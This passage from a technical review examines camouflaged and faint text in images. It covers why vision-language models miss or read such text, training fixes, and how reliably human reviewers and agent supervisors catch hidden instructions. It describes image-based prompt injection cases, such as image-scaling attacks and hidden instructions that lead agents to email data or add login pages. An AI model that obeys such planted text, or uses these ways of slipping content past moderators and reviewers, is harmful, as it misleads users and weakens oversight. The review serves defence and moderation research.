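Li and colleagues presented shrinking as a nearly complete remedy, and DecoyBench seems to support this. The SquintBench results are much less encouraging. Peng and colleagues replaced each image with a copy at one eighth of its original width and height, or with a copy of 40 × 40 pixels:

| Model | Original | One eighth | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
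| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Shrinking the image helped Gemini and the Qwen models but not GPT-6 Astra, which replied even more often that it could not read or view the image. Claude Opus 5's score halved with the smallest copy.

The SquintBench images could be harder, since many contain several lines of text and detailed Chinese characters. But the studies' results on HC-Bench also differ. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, shrank its pictures to 64 pixels on the longer side for a small Qwen model. Peng and colleagues used the same two reductions as before, and the table gives the better result for each model.

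| Study | Model | Hidden words read, original | Hidden words read, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 98% |
| | Qwen2-VL-72B | 2% | 100% |
| Chen and Soydaner | Qwen2-VL-2B | 5% | 5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 34% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 20% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 13% |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 2% | 29% |

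Chen and Soydaner attribute their result to their model's small size. Small size cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so much worse than their predecessors.

The size of the shrunken images doesn't explain it either. HC-Bench pictures are 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side, so one eighth is 64 to 180 pixels, mostly within the range Li and colleagues recommend. The 40-pixel copies are within it too. But Li and colleagues chose that range by testing a single picture, and they don't say what size they used for each of the others. If they picked the best size for each picture, their results would be better than those from one fixed reduction.

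Tu and colleagues found that the best reduction depends on the size of the hidden letters. They blurred and shrank each picture to three different degrees and gave the results to Qwen3-VL-8B along with the original:

| Copy added to the original | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reduction | 76% | 65% | 47% |
| Middle | 54% | 91% | 75% |
| Mildest | 15% | 87% | 88% |
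| All three | 77% | 92% | 92% |

Blurring also mattered. With shrinking alone, the model read 32% of the large characters, even when it was given all three sizes. The full method improved every model tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still read only 42% of the characters in realistic scenes.

The disagreement over HC-Bench most likely comes from how Li and colleagues asked their questions. If a model failed to find the hidden word, they asked a follow-up question that contained it, and a person judged the replies. A model could therefore have received credit for agreeing that the word was there. Models rarely agreed when they saw the original pictures, so they were not agreeing with everything, but they may have been more willing to agree when they saw a blurry thumbnail. The study reports no test with wrong words or with pictures that contained no hidden text.

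Another reason to doubt the near-perfect scores is that people may not be able to read most of these words. Peng and colleagues asked two people to read the 56 hidden words in HC-Bench, allowing them to squint, and they read 20 on average (35.7%). Two readers are too few for a precise estimate, but it would be surprising if Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini could read all 56 unaided. By that estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34% is about as good as a person's score.

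The same concern applies to Chen and Soydaner's own remedy. They gave their small Qwen model seven versions of each picture, with changes like higher contrast, traced edges or blur, and counted a success if it gave a valid answer to any of them. Accuracy on HC-Bench rose from 17.0% to 98.2%. They followed Li and colleagues' prompts and scoring rules, so the model may also have received the hidden word as a hint. If it had a 40% chance of wrongly saying "yes" to each version, independently of the others, the chance of at least one "yes" in seven would be 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%.

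DecoyBench avoids these problems because its prompts did not reveal the hidden text and it counted only exact transcripts. Shrinking the image clearly works for plain letters of a predictable size, but a single reduction leaves much of the text unread in the moderation system's more varied images. Testing one model with both sets of prompts on the same HC-Bench pictures, with some wrong hints, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

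Shrinking images to 64 pixels also left the models in DecoyBench unable to read any of the outline text. Keeping the original image alongside the smaller copies avoids this. In Tu and colleagues' tests, doing so hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions about images, but it nearly tripled the number of input tokens. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an additional copy at one eighth of the size, its SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to 59.0, but its score on questions about diagrams fell from 87 to 52. A moderation system could limit this drop by checking the small copy in a separate request and using the original for everything else.

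### Cut and overlaid characters

Some text is easy for people to read and hard for models, even though it is neither faint nor hidden in a scene. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and printed the first half in red and the second in green, one over the other. In "hardware", for example, "hard" and "ware" occupy the same space.

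Ten native speakers of the relevant languages read everything correctly. No model identified more than about 5% of the idioms, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, at 20%. Explaining how the words had been put together usually improved results on the English words slightly. More than half of the attempts at "keyboard" succeeded, but none of the attempts at "hardware" did.

People may not score perfectly on other images of this kind. In the *GestaltBench* study, they read 63% of the easier fused Chinese characters and 43% of the harder ones, which came from artistic designs found online. They still did far better than the best models, which read 1% and 8% respectively.

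Shrinking is unlikely to help here, because both halves of each word have equally fine strokes. For the English words, software could separate the red letters from the green ones before a model reads them. A moderation system would need a different remedy for each kind of camouflage and would have to know which kinds to expect.

### What a model reviewer lets through

Platforms that use a model to review images can approve images containing text that the model misses but users can read. The SquintBench images are direct evidence, because they come from a working system whose reviewing model reported no text in them. They don't show how common such images are, since the researchers collected only examples of the problem.

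Users may also find hidden text easier to read than a moderation model does. Apps usually display profile photos as thumbnails, which removes the fine detail that hides the text, while the model may receive the full-size upload. This is the reverse of the image-scaling attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, in which only the model's smaller copy contained readable text.

Qu and colleagues measured how often models miss hateful words and symbols camouflaged in images. They generated 1,860 scenes from 62 hateful messages, and people could make out the message in 1,571 of them. They then tested nine vision-language models and six moderation classifiers, which label an image as safe or unsafe. The best classifier flagged at most 24.5% of the images, and the best vision-language model at most 10.2%. The four commercial classifiers, from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, never flagged more than 2%.

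Camouflage doesn't explain all of these failures, since Google's classifier flagged none of the hateful words even when they were in plain view. The effect of camouflage is clearer with GPT-4o, which flagged every plainly visible word and symbol but only about 3% of the camouflaged ones. These models are now old, but the SquintBench results suggest that newer ones still have trouble finding the text.

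Not every user will see such a message, though. Three members of the research team, who knew the list of possible messages, looked for them in the original images. They missed 540 of the 1,571 and found those only in blurred or shrunken copies. They missed 59% of the hateful words. Someone scrolling past would probably miss more at full size, but could still see the message in a thumbnail or after someone pointed it out.

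Blurring the images and increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. Qu and colleagues counted only how many hateful images each model flagged, so this doesn't show how many harmless ones it would also have flagged. Chen and Soydaner included harmless pictures with hidden digits in their tests. Simple filters then had a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on harmful and harmless images) of at most about 60%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

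Their own system reached 93.2%. It compares several filtered versions of an image with a library of known hateful words and symbols, and learns which version to rely on for each image. This suits a platform blocking a fixed list of slurs, but it would not find a web address missing from the library. Many SquintBench images contain new addresses and contact details, which a model can catch only by reading the hidden text itself.

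## Why models miss coarse text, and what training changes

A model might miss squint text because its vision encoder loses the letters, or because the encoder passes on enough information but the language model fails to use it. Peng and colleagues, who built SquintBench, tried to find out which by examining the internal activity of one open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Outsiders cannot examine Claude, GPT or Gemini this way, so the diagnosis may not apply to them.

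### Looking for letters inside the encoder

Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a network has calculated for an image, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the average of the encoder's vectors for all the patches in the image, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers fit w and b to labelled images without changing the model, then test the probe on images they held back. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, but the information may still be there in a more complicated form if the probe fails. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026), which uses similar probes, therefore describes them as measuring how accessible information is, not how much of it exists.

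Peng and colleagues scored their probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen image with hidden text a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The first probes had to detect whether an image contained hidden text. The researchers generated 500 pairs of scenes, one with a hidden string and one made by the same process but with a blank in place of the letters. The AUC was between 0.956 and 0.981 at all five encoder layers they tested, and fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the labels. When the text-free images came from a different process, the AUC rose to between 0.984 and 0.996, probably because the probe was partly detecting the process.

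Identifying the hidden characters was much harder. For each of ten Chinese characters and ten Latin letters, a probe had to separate images with it from images without it. At the best layer, the average AUC was 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin. The encoder's output therefore shows that something is hidden in the picture but only weakly indicates which characters it contains.

Averaging over the whole image could produce this result even if the encoder had kept the letters' shapes, because the average discards the position of each stroke. The researchers therefore tried averaging smaller sets of patches at the same layer:

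| Patches averaged | AUC for identifying characters |
|---|---|
| Those lying on the letters' strokes | 0.774 |
| The same number, chosen at random from the area around the text | 0.684 |
| Those under the same stroke pattern, moved to another position | 0.649 |

Selecting the patches on the strokes gives the probe both the location and the shape of the letters. Moving the pattern preserves the shape but removes the location, and the AUC falls by 0.125. The shape of the selection therefore explains only part of the result.

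It is less clear that knowing roughly where the text is would help. Peng and colleagues conclude that it does, because random patches from the text area scored higher than the same number from the whole image. But they don't say which script these scores are for. If it was Chinese, the text-area score of 0.684 is worse than the 0.718 they got by averaging every patch.

Merging neighbouring patches before they reach the language model changed the AUC by at most 0.018, so the letters do not disappear at that step. Both scripts were easiest to identify in the middle of the encoder. Kitessa and Zhao found a similar pattern in two other encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, where probes estimated the strength of coarse and fine patterns better from a middle layer than from the final output.

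### Fine texture, too many tokens or low contrast

Shrinking or blurring an image can reveal squint text, but both operations change several things at once. Peng and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the improvement:

- **Masking:** fine texture hides the letters, and blurring removes it.
- **Dilution:** the language model divides its attention among all the image's tokens, and a smaller image has fewer tokens competing with those that cover the letters.
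- **Low contrast:** the letters differ too little in brightness from their surroundings.

To separate masking from dilution, they blurred the SquintBench images without changing the number of tokens. They did this at the original size, where the typical image used 400 tokens, and again with the image reduced to 64 tokens. These are the ANLS scores:

| Tokens | Not blurred | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
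| Original number, typically 400 | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| 64 | 29.2 | 67.0 |

Blurring helped in both cases, which supports the masking explanation. Reducing the number of tokens without blurring added only about 3 points. But the experiment does not rule out dilution, because blurring helped far more with 64 tokens than with 400. Fewer tokens may have made the blurred letters easier to use, or the larger gain may have come from the stronger blur used on the 64-token images. Reducing an image to 64 tokens also removes some fine detail, so even the 3 points may not come from the token count.

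An appendix may contain cleaner evidence for masking than for dilution. In the previous section's comparison, Qwen3.5-9B scored 30 points higher on copies of 40 × 40 pixels than on copies at one eighth of the original width. Qwen's software enlarges both to about 256 × 256 pixels, so the model receives 64 tokens either way and the letters fill about the same share of the picture, which rules out dilution as the explanation. The main difference is that the 40-pixel copies contain about a quarter as much fine detail, measured as the share of the image's variation in patterns finer than 16 pixels per cycle, so masking can explain the higher score. However, Claude Opus 5 did worse on the smaller copies, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

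Tu and colleagues' method greatly improved accuracy while nearly tripling the number of tokens, which is also evidence against a simple version of dilution. For large characters, blurring alone fell short, as shrinking alone had. Qwen3-VL-8B read 43% of them after blurring alone and 77% after both. If masking by fine texture were the whole problem for large characters, blurring alone would have worked about as well as the combination, so the size of the characters relative to the patches probably matters too.

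They also measured where attention went in a CLIP encoder. On plain images of characters, nearly all of the most strongly attended areas were on the characters. On camouflaged images the share was 59.6%, and it rose to 73.7% as they removed fine detail. This fits their explanation that texture draws attention away from the letters. But attention could also return to the letters because removing fine detail makes them easier to recognise.

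Li and colleagues made an earlier, weaker version of the dilution argument in the HC-Bench study. They counted about 1,000 near-identical tokens in a full-size image and about 10 in a shrunken one, and concluded that the repeated tokens had hidden the text. But a 128 × 128 pixel image contains only about 80 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so shrinking the image was bound to reduce the number of repeated tokens.

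For low contrast, Peng and colleagues tried several filters at full size:

| Change to the image | ANLS |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4 |
| Raise local contrast | 25.9 |
| Smooth the texture but keep strong edges | 32.2 |
| Reduce the image to three brightness levels | 37.2 |
| Remove medium-scale detail, keep coarse and fine | 11.2 |

Raising the contrast didn't help. Peng and colleagues say that contrast changes helped much less than removing fine detail, which is true if the comparison is with the 67.0 they reached with 64 tokens. At full size, though, reducing the image to three brightness levels worked about as well as blurring it, which added between 5 and 14 points depending on the strength of the blur. Reducing the brightness levels also flattens texture, so this result doesn't support the low-contrast explanation, but it makes the evidence against it less clear.

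Low contrast and masking are also hard to separate in principle. Raising the contrast of an image strengthens the texture along with the letters, so the letters are no easier to pick out. Legibility seems to depend on how strong the letters are compared with the texture on top of them, which could fit either explanation.

### Learning from a better view

Adding a small copy of each image helped Qwen3.5-9B read squint text but made it much worse at diagrams. Peng and colleagues therefore used the small copy only during training, to teach the model to read the original on its own. Their method uses two copies of the same model:

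1. The "student" receives the original image and writes a transcript.
2. The "teacher", which never changes, receives the original, a copy at one eighth of the size, and the correct transcript.
3. At each token of the student's transcript, both calculate how likely every possible next token is, given what the student has written so far.
4. The training process adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

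The measure of how far apart they are is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's and m is the average of the two, it is

½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where the sums run over the possible tokens. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. To save work, the researchers tracked the student's 100 likeliest tokens separately and grouped the rest together.

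Ordinary fine-tuning treats every wrong character as equally wrong, whereas the teacher's probabilities indicate which wrong characters are closer to the right one. In one example, the untrained model's alternatives to the right Chinese character mostly sounded like it, but with the small copy they mostly looked like it.

The training set had about 5,900 examples. Roughly 2,200 were computer-generated pictures with hidden text, and the rest were ordinary reading tasks, questions about book covers, and pictures whose correct transcript was empty. For comparison, the researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on correct transcripts and using reinforcement learning to reward it for accurate ones.

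| Method | SquintBench | Diagrams (AI2D) | Documents (DocVQA) | General reading (OCRBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
| Small copy added, no training | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 728 |
| Teacher and student | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

The teacher method gave by far the best score on hidden text and avoided the large drop on diagrams. But the model's score on documents fell from 4.1 to 7.0 points below perfect, which would matter to anyone using the same model to process paperwork. A platform could avoid this by using the trained model only to check for hidden text.

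The trained model also read 44.6% of the hidden words in HC-Bench, up from 1.8% before training and above the two human readers' average. HC-Bench's pictures and many of the training pictures come from the same kind of image generator, so this is only a modest test of whether the skill transfers. Peng and colleagues don't report how often the trained model finds text in pictures that contain none. A platform would need to know this because most profile photos have no hidden message.

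### Why the teacher needs both the small copy and the answer

The student scored 41.8 when its teacher had only the correct transcript as extra help, and 54.7 when the teacher had only the small copy. The transcript alone should have been a very good guide, so the low score needs explaining.

The researchers looked at 123 images that contained text but for which the untrained student was about to report none. A teacher given the correct transcript but no small copy also favoured the empty answer for 106 of them, compared with only 5 when it had the small copy as well. Without the small copy, the teacher therefore often reinforced the mistake that the training was meant to correct.

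However, showing the text may be only part of how the small copy helps. When the researchers replaced it with a small copy of a different image, the student still scored 78.6, which is 10 points below the result with the right copy but 37 points above the result with none. Perhaps any second picture makes the teacher less likely to favour an empty answer, but Peng and colleagues did not repeat the 123-image test with mismatched copies.

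The method also depends on the teacher using the correct transcript it is given. On InternVL3.5-8B, the method raised the score from 12.1 to 73.4, but on the smaller Ministral 3-3B it raised the score only from 6.9 to 12.5, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.1. Ministral was a poor teacher, and its transcripts averaged an ANLS of only 31 even when it was given the correct one. In one case, it was given an author's name as the answer but described the book instead.

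### The encoder has to change

Peng and colleagues' training results only partly support their argument that a model's internal representation already contains the evidence it needs and that the model fails to use it. Training the language model while leaving the encoder unchanged raised the SquintBench score only to 29.3, whereas training the encoder alone raised it to 71.1. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.3 when the encoder was left unchanged and 72.5 when it was trained. If the encoder had already passed on the letters in a usable form, training the language model should have helped much more.

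After training, the probes' AUC for identifying hidden characters also rose, from 0.718 to 0.975 for Chinese and from 0.612 to 0.779 for Latin. Yet the trained model transcribed Latin letters in SquintBench better than Chinese characters, scoring 94 on Latin and 84 on Chinese. The probe results did not predict which script the model would read better, although the test images were different.

Another experiment tested whether the trained model reads from the letters' location. When the researchers replaced the tokens on and around the letters with an average background token, accuracy on 200 generated images fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of background tokens had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the tokens on and around the letters, but it could still read most of the images without them. The encoder may have spread information about the letters to tokens elsewhere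 in the image, which would be normal for this kind of network.

Tu and colleagues concluded that training alone cannot reliably fix the problem. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 camouflaged images, its accuracy on similar images rose only from 11.6% to 22.9%. The model without fine-tuning reached 77.9% when given blurred and shrunken copies. But Tu and colleagues adjusted only a small set of add-on weights, while Peng and colleagues retrained the whole model and got a large improvement even from ordinary fine-tuning. The failure therefore looks more like a lack of suitable training than a fixed limit of the model's design.

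It is uncertain why ordinary training leaves this gap. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders may become less sensitive to coarse patterns because broad areas of light and shade in photographs often come from the lighting. Ignoring these areas would help a model recognise the same object in sun and shadow, but would also make it miss a word formed by shading.

### Could a preference for edges explain faint text?

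If models rely heavily on fine detail, this might also help explain why they read faint text that people overlook. Faint text usually has thin, sharp strokes. On a screen with 96 pixels per inch viewed from 60 centimetres, strokes and gaps one pixel wide form a pattern of about 20 cycles per degree. This is five times finer than the pattern people see best, so they need much more contrast to see it. For a model, thin and thick strokes differ from the background by the same number of brightness levels, and a preference for edges could make the thin strokes easier to detect.

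This is an inference from indirect evidence. The closest test is DecoyBench, where models read the thin outlines and missed the soft shading in the same place. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* suggests that models may prioritize fine detail when both are present. But the outlines were easy for people to see, and the researchers never made them fainter, so models might favor outlines over shading and still be unable to read outlines at very low contrast.

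Two studies of contrast sensitivity, neither of which used letters, had mixed results. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that some models were more sensitive than people to fine patterns. In an appendix, they also tested two caption-trained encoders, CLIP and SigLIP2, by checking whether each image better matched a caption describing a pattern or one describing a flat image. Both had flatter and higher sensitivity curves than the other models, which would help them detect faint, fine detail. But a network that favoured the "pattern" caption for any image would also appear very sensitive. Cai and colleagues found that encoders were generally less sensitive than people to low contrast.

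Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests of harmful requests also fit a preference for edges, since heavy blur reduced success far more than halving the contrast did. However, halving the contrast was only a mild test, and blur heavy enough to merge the strokes of 20-pixel type would stop people from reading it too.

Models may not need a preference for edges to read faint text. In the phone-screenshot experiments, several models read every phrase at 2% opacity, but they may have used small differences in pixel values, which would work whether the letters were sharp or soft. People may also miss such text because they aren't looking for it, which has nothing to do with how models process edges.

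A direct test would show people and models the same faint words with sharp and softened edges, at several sizes and the same contrast. If the models' reliance on edges explains the gap, softening the letters should reduce their reading accuracy much more than people's.

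## How far human inspection of images can be relied on

A person can check an image and still miss text that a model acts on. The letters may be too small or faint to make out on their screen, in which case zooming in or raising the contrast can help. The letters may be clear enough, but the person doesn't look at them or doesn't take them in, and needs something to direct their attention. Or the person may be looking at a different picture from the one the model received, in which case checking more carefully won't help until they see the model's copy. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) divides such failures more finely and includes everyday cases, such as missing a repeated word in a carefully proofread email.

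Nobody appears to have published a test of how often reviewers notice hidden instructions in images during their normal work, or how often people supervising an agent notice when it encounters them. The best evidence comes from related tasks, such as reading X-rays, screening baggage and watching an agent use manipulative web pages.

None of the common aids to inspection works for both kinds of text:

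| Aid | Text that models read and people miss | Text that people read and models miss |
|---|---|---|
| Magnification | Reveals small, crisp letters | Can make broad shapes harder to recognise |
| Contrast stretching | Reveals faint letters on even backgrounds | Little help |
| Thumbnail or blurred copy | Erases small letters | Helps people and some models |
| The copy the model received | Reveals text that appears only after resizing | Doesn't show what the model failed to read |
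| A model's transcript | Lists text the model can read, wherever it is | Usually leaves the text out |

### Letters too small or faint to make out

Magnification works well on small, crisp letters, but it is slow. At 400%, a picture that normally fills the screen takes 16 views. If a reviewer spends two seconds on each view, 1,000 pictures take almost nine hours.

Zooming in helps less with crowding, because the clear space a letter needs around it grows in proportion to its distance from the point of gaze. Doubling the size of the picture doubles both the space around the letter and its distance from the detail the person is looking at, so the letter is no easier to identify until the person moves their gaze closer to it.

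Magnification also leaves faint letters just as faint. Contrast stretching takes a range of pixel values, from a to b, and spreads it over the whole scale:

new value = 255 × (v − a) / (b − a)

Here v is the original value, and anything outside the range becomes solid black or white. Suppose a white page (255) contains letters at 250, as in one condition in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. Stretching the 245–255 range moves the letters to about 128 and leaves the page white, which raises the contrast ratio from about 1.04:1 to about 4:1.

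Stretching a page's full range of pixel values changes nothing if the page also contains black type, because the values already run from 0 to 255. A narrower range that reveals near-white letters would turn mid-grey letters and their background equally black, so review software would have to step through several narrow ranges. In a photograph, stretching also strengthens grain, shadows and compression marks, so it should work best on walls and sky, where faint text is also most likely to influence a model.

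Text formed by broad shading needs the opposite treatment, blurring or shrinking. Qu and colleagues spotted about a third of the camouflaged hateful messages only in blurred or shrunken copies. A smaller screen may have a similar effect. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, 97 people on phones and 17 on desktop computers judged posts with hidden words. When the words were formed by differences in brightness, phone users recognised 89% of the posts as harmful and desktop users 68%. The desktop group was small, and people used their own devices, so something other than screen size could explain the difference.

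### Text in plain view of someone looking for something else

The people in that test did not know that the pictures might contain hidden words. They recognised between 64% and 89% of the posts as harmful across the three kinds of camouflage and both kinds of device. Four other people, who knew to look for hidden words, found 96% to 98% of them.

The two results measure different things, because someone can read the word and still misjudge the post. The first figure may also be too high for ordinary reviewing, because each picture contained a sentence with a word missing, which gave people a reason to search for it. Each person judged six posts, all from a collection of harmful ones, so anyone who called every post harmful would have scored 100%.

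People can miss much more obvious things when they are busy with another task, an effect called inattentional blindness. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Each scan was a stack of image slices, and the researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla across five slices in one stack. Only four radiologists reported it.

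Many of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. It was already large enough to see, so magnifying the image would not have helped them. Lung nodules are small, round and white, while the gorilla was large, irregular and black. Wolfe suggests that searching for one kind of target can steer attention away from another. A moderator checking a photograph for violence could overlook a line of text on a wall in the same way.

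Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from missing unexpected objects. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The studies were small, and the data are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit of expertise to a slight disadvantage. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, perhaps because they had learned what to ignore.

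According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can be less likely to notice others. If this applies to text, a reviewer who has read a prominent caption may be less likely to find a faint line beneath it.

Asking reviewers to look for writing should help with all of these problems, although the request may lose its effect if they rarely find any. A direct test could follow the design of *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), in which physicians interpreted four written radiology reports. One report contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and the researchers recorded who noticed. A similar study could plant a written instruction in one of a set of images and record which reviewers notice it.

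### When hidden text is rare

People miss things more often when they are rare, even when they know what they are looking for. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this with untrained volunteers, who searched for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed tools far more often when 2% of the pictures contained one than when half did. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they were more reluctant to say a tool was present. In a similar task, lowering the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

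The effect also occurs in professionals. Wolfe reports a study in which radiologists read 100 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also added the same cases to the hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancer remained rare. In the normal workload, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice as many as when they read the cases together.

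Hidden text may be rarer still. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Their success depended on how often each particular item appeared, so a moderator who regularly finds banned images could still be poor at finding hidden text.

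Suppose that one image in 10,000 contains hidden text and a reviewer catches 70% of it. A million images contain 100 with hidden text, and the reviewer misses 30. These are the results if rarity lowers the detection rate:

| Assumption | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Miss rate doubles, as it roughly did for the radiologists | 40 | 60 |
| Reviewer catches 27%, as in the game | 27 | 73 |

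A 70% detection rate measured in a test where half the images contain text could therefore be seriously misleading. The 27% figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from people playing a phone game. But a rate of one image in 10,000 is less than a tenth of the game's cutoff for ultra-rare items.

False alarms add to the difficulty. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless images, the flagged set will contain about 10,000 false alarms and at most 70 real cases. Someone then has to check every flagged image, and a reviewer who tries to flag fewer will probably miss more hidden text.

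The example also treats images as arriving at random, whereas an attacker can try repeatedly. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of detecting each image and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends five has an 83% chance of getting at least one through. A platform might, however, block the sender after the first detection.

### Reducing misses

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target was present but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. When allowed to correct their last response, they fixed many of these mistakes. An undo button might be enough for these errors, but it can't help someone who never saw the text.

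Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest another cause. They had 60 people search among Ls for a letter T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the 1,420 searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, wandering attention accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The result relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and hidden text is probably far rarer than 10%. But it suggests that long sessions of harmless images are themselves a problem.

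Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists measures tried in an earlier set of seven experiments, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only measure that raised detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling them after each search whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. Wolfe cites some evidence that the method works for airport screeners. A platform could do this by starting each shift with test images, many of them containing hidden text, and showing reviewers what they had missed.

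*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that scattering a few test images through the normal workload detected no more targets than having a second person screen the images. If two reviewers each caught 70% of hidden text independently, together they would miss it in 9 of 100 images containing it, instead of 30. If each caught 27%, they would still miss 53. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because text faint enough for one person to miss is harder for the next person too.

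### People supervising an agent

A person watching an agent has less time to inspect each page and usually also has to follow the agent's actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with dark patterns, page designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants completed some tasks themselves. In others, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and could pause it or reject the agent's actions.

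The table gives the share of participants who avoided four of the 16 patterns:

| Pattern | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Important information buried where people seldom look | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary demand to register | 40% | 25% |

The paper says that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its detailed results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The percentages suggest that only about ten people encountered each pattern in each condition, so individual rates are imprecise. Buried information is the pattern most like hidden text, and most people missed it even when supervising.

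Although participants avoided harm better when supervising an agent, they were slightly more likely to say that they hadn't noticed any manipulation (66%, compared with 59% when working alone). They often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Watching for unexpected actions could also stop an agent that follows a hidden instruction to email private data. It is less likely to work when the instruction fits the task, like the extra login page that coding agents added in DeepKeep's demonstration.

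Participants tended to look only at whatever the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, which were shown side by side, and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Text in an unused corner of the page would be easy to miss under these conditions.

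People were more careful when the agent asked them to confirm an action, and nearly always examined it before approving. It may therefore be better to ask people for confirmation before the agent sends data or spends money than to expect them to inspect every page. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations become "blind approvals" if people can't see what the agent based its decision on. For hidden text, a useful request would show the words on the page that led to the action.

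### Showing people the model's copy

Even careful inspection can't find text that isn't in the picture on the reviewer's screen, as with the image-scaling attack, the undisplayed corners of phone screenshots and Ghostcommit. The remedy is to show people the copy of the image that the model receives, as Trail of Bits recommended.

If a browser shrinks an image to fit the window, small letters can disappear, so reviewers need a view in which each image pixel fills at least one screen pixel. If an agent crops or enlarges parts of the image, reviewers need to see those versions too. For PDF files and web pages, they also need the extracted text, because a picture of the page won't show white text on a white background.

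Making a new copy of an image doesn't make it safe. Sun and colleagues resized pictures containing faint logos or captured them in screenshots, and found that the logos could still influence an image editor. Faint text has the same low contrast in the model's copy, and the study's 30 volunteers overlooked most of the faintest marks, so reviewers still need the other aids when they inspect that copy.

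### Transcripts made by a model

A person reading a transcript doesn't have to search the image for text. Faint letters appear as ordinary type, and a line in the corner of a picture is as legible as the headline. A transcript can reveal much of the text that models can read but people tend to overlook, because several models can read very faint writing on plain backgrounds. Ideally, the model that makes the transcript reads at least as well as the model it is protecting. Given enlarged crops, it can also find letters too small for the other model to read.

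A reviewer can also miss a planted sentence in a transcript several pages long, because it is a rare target. Software could make it easier to find by listing the smallest and faintest lines first, since legitimate text is seldom barely visible.

A transcript is much less useful for squint text, because models often return nothing or only the decoy text. Models can also invent text, or obey an instruction in the image instead of copying it. The reviewer should therefore always see the image and a thumbnail of it beside the transcript.

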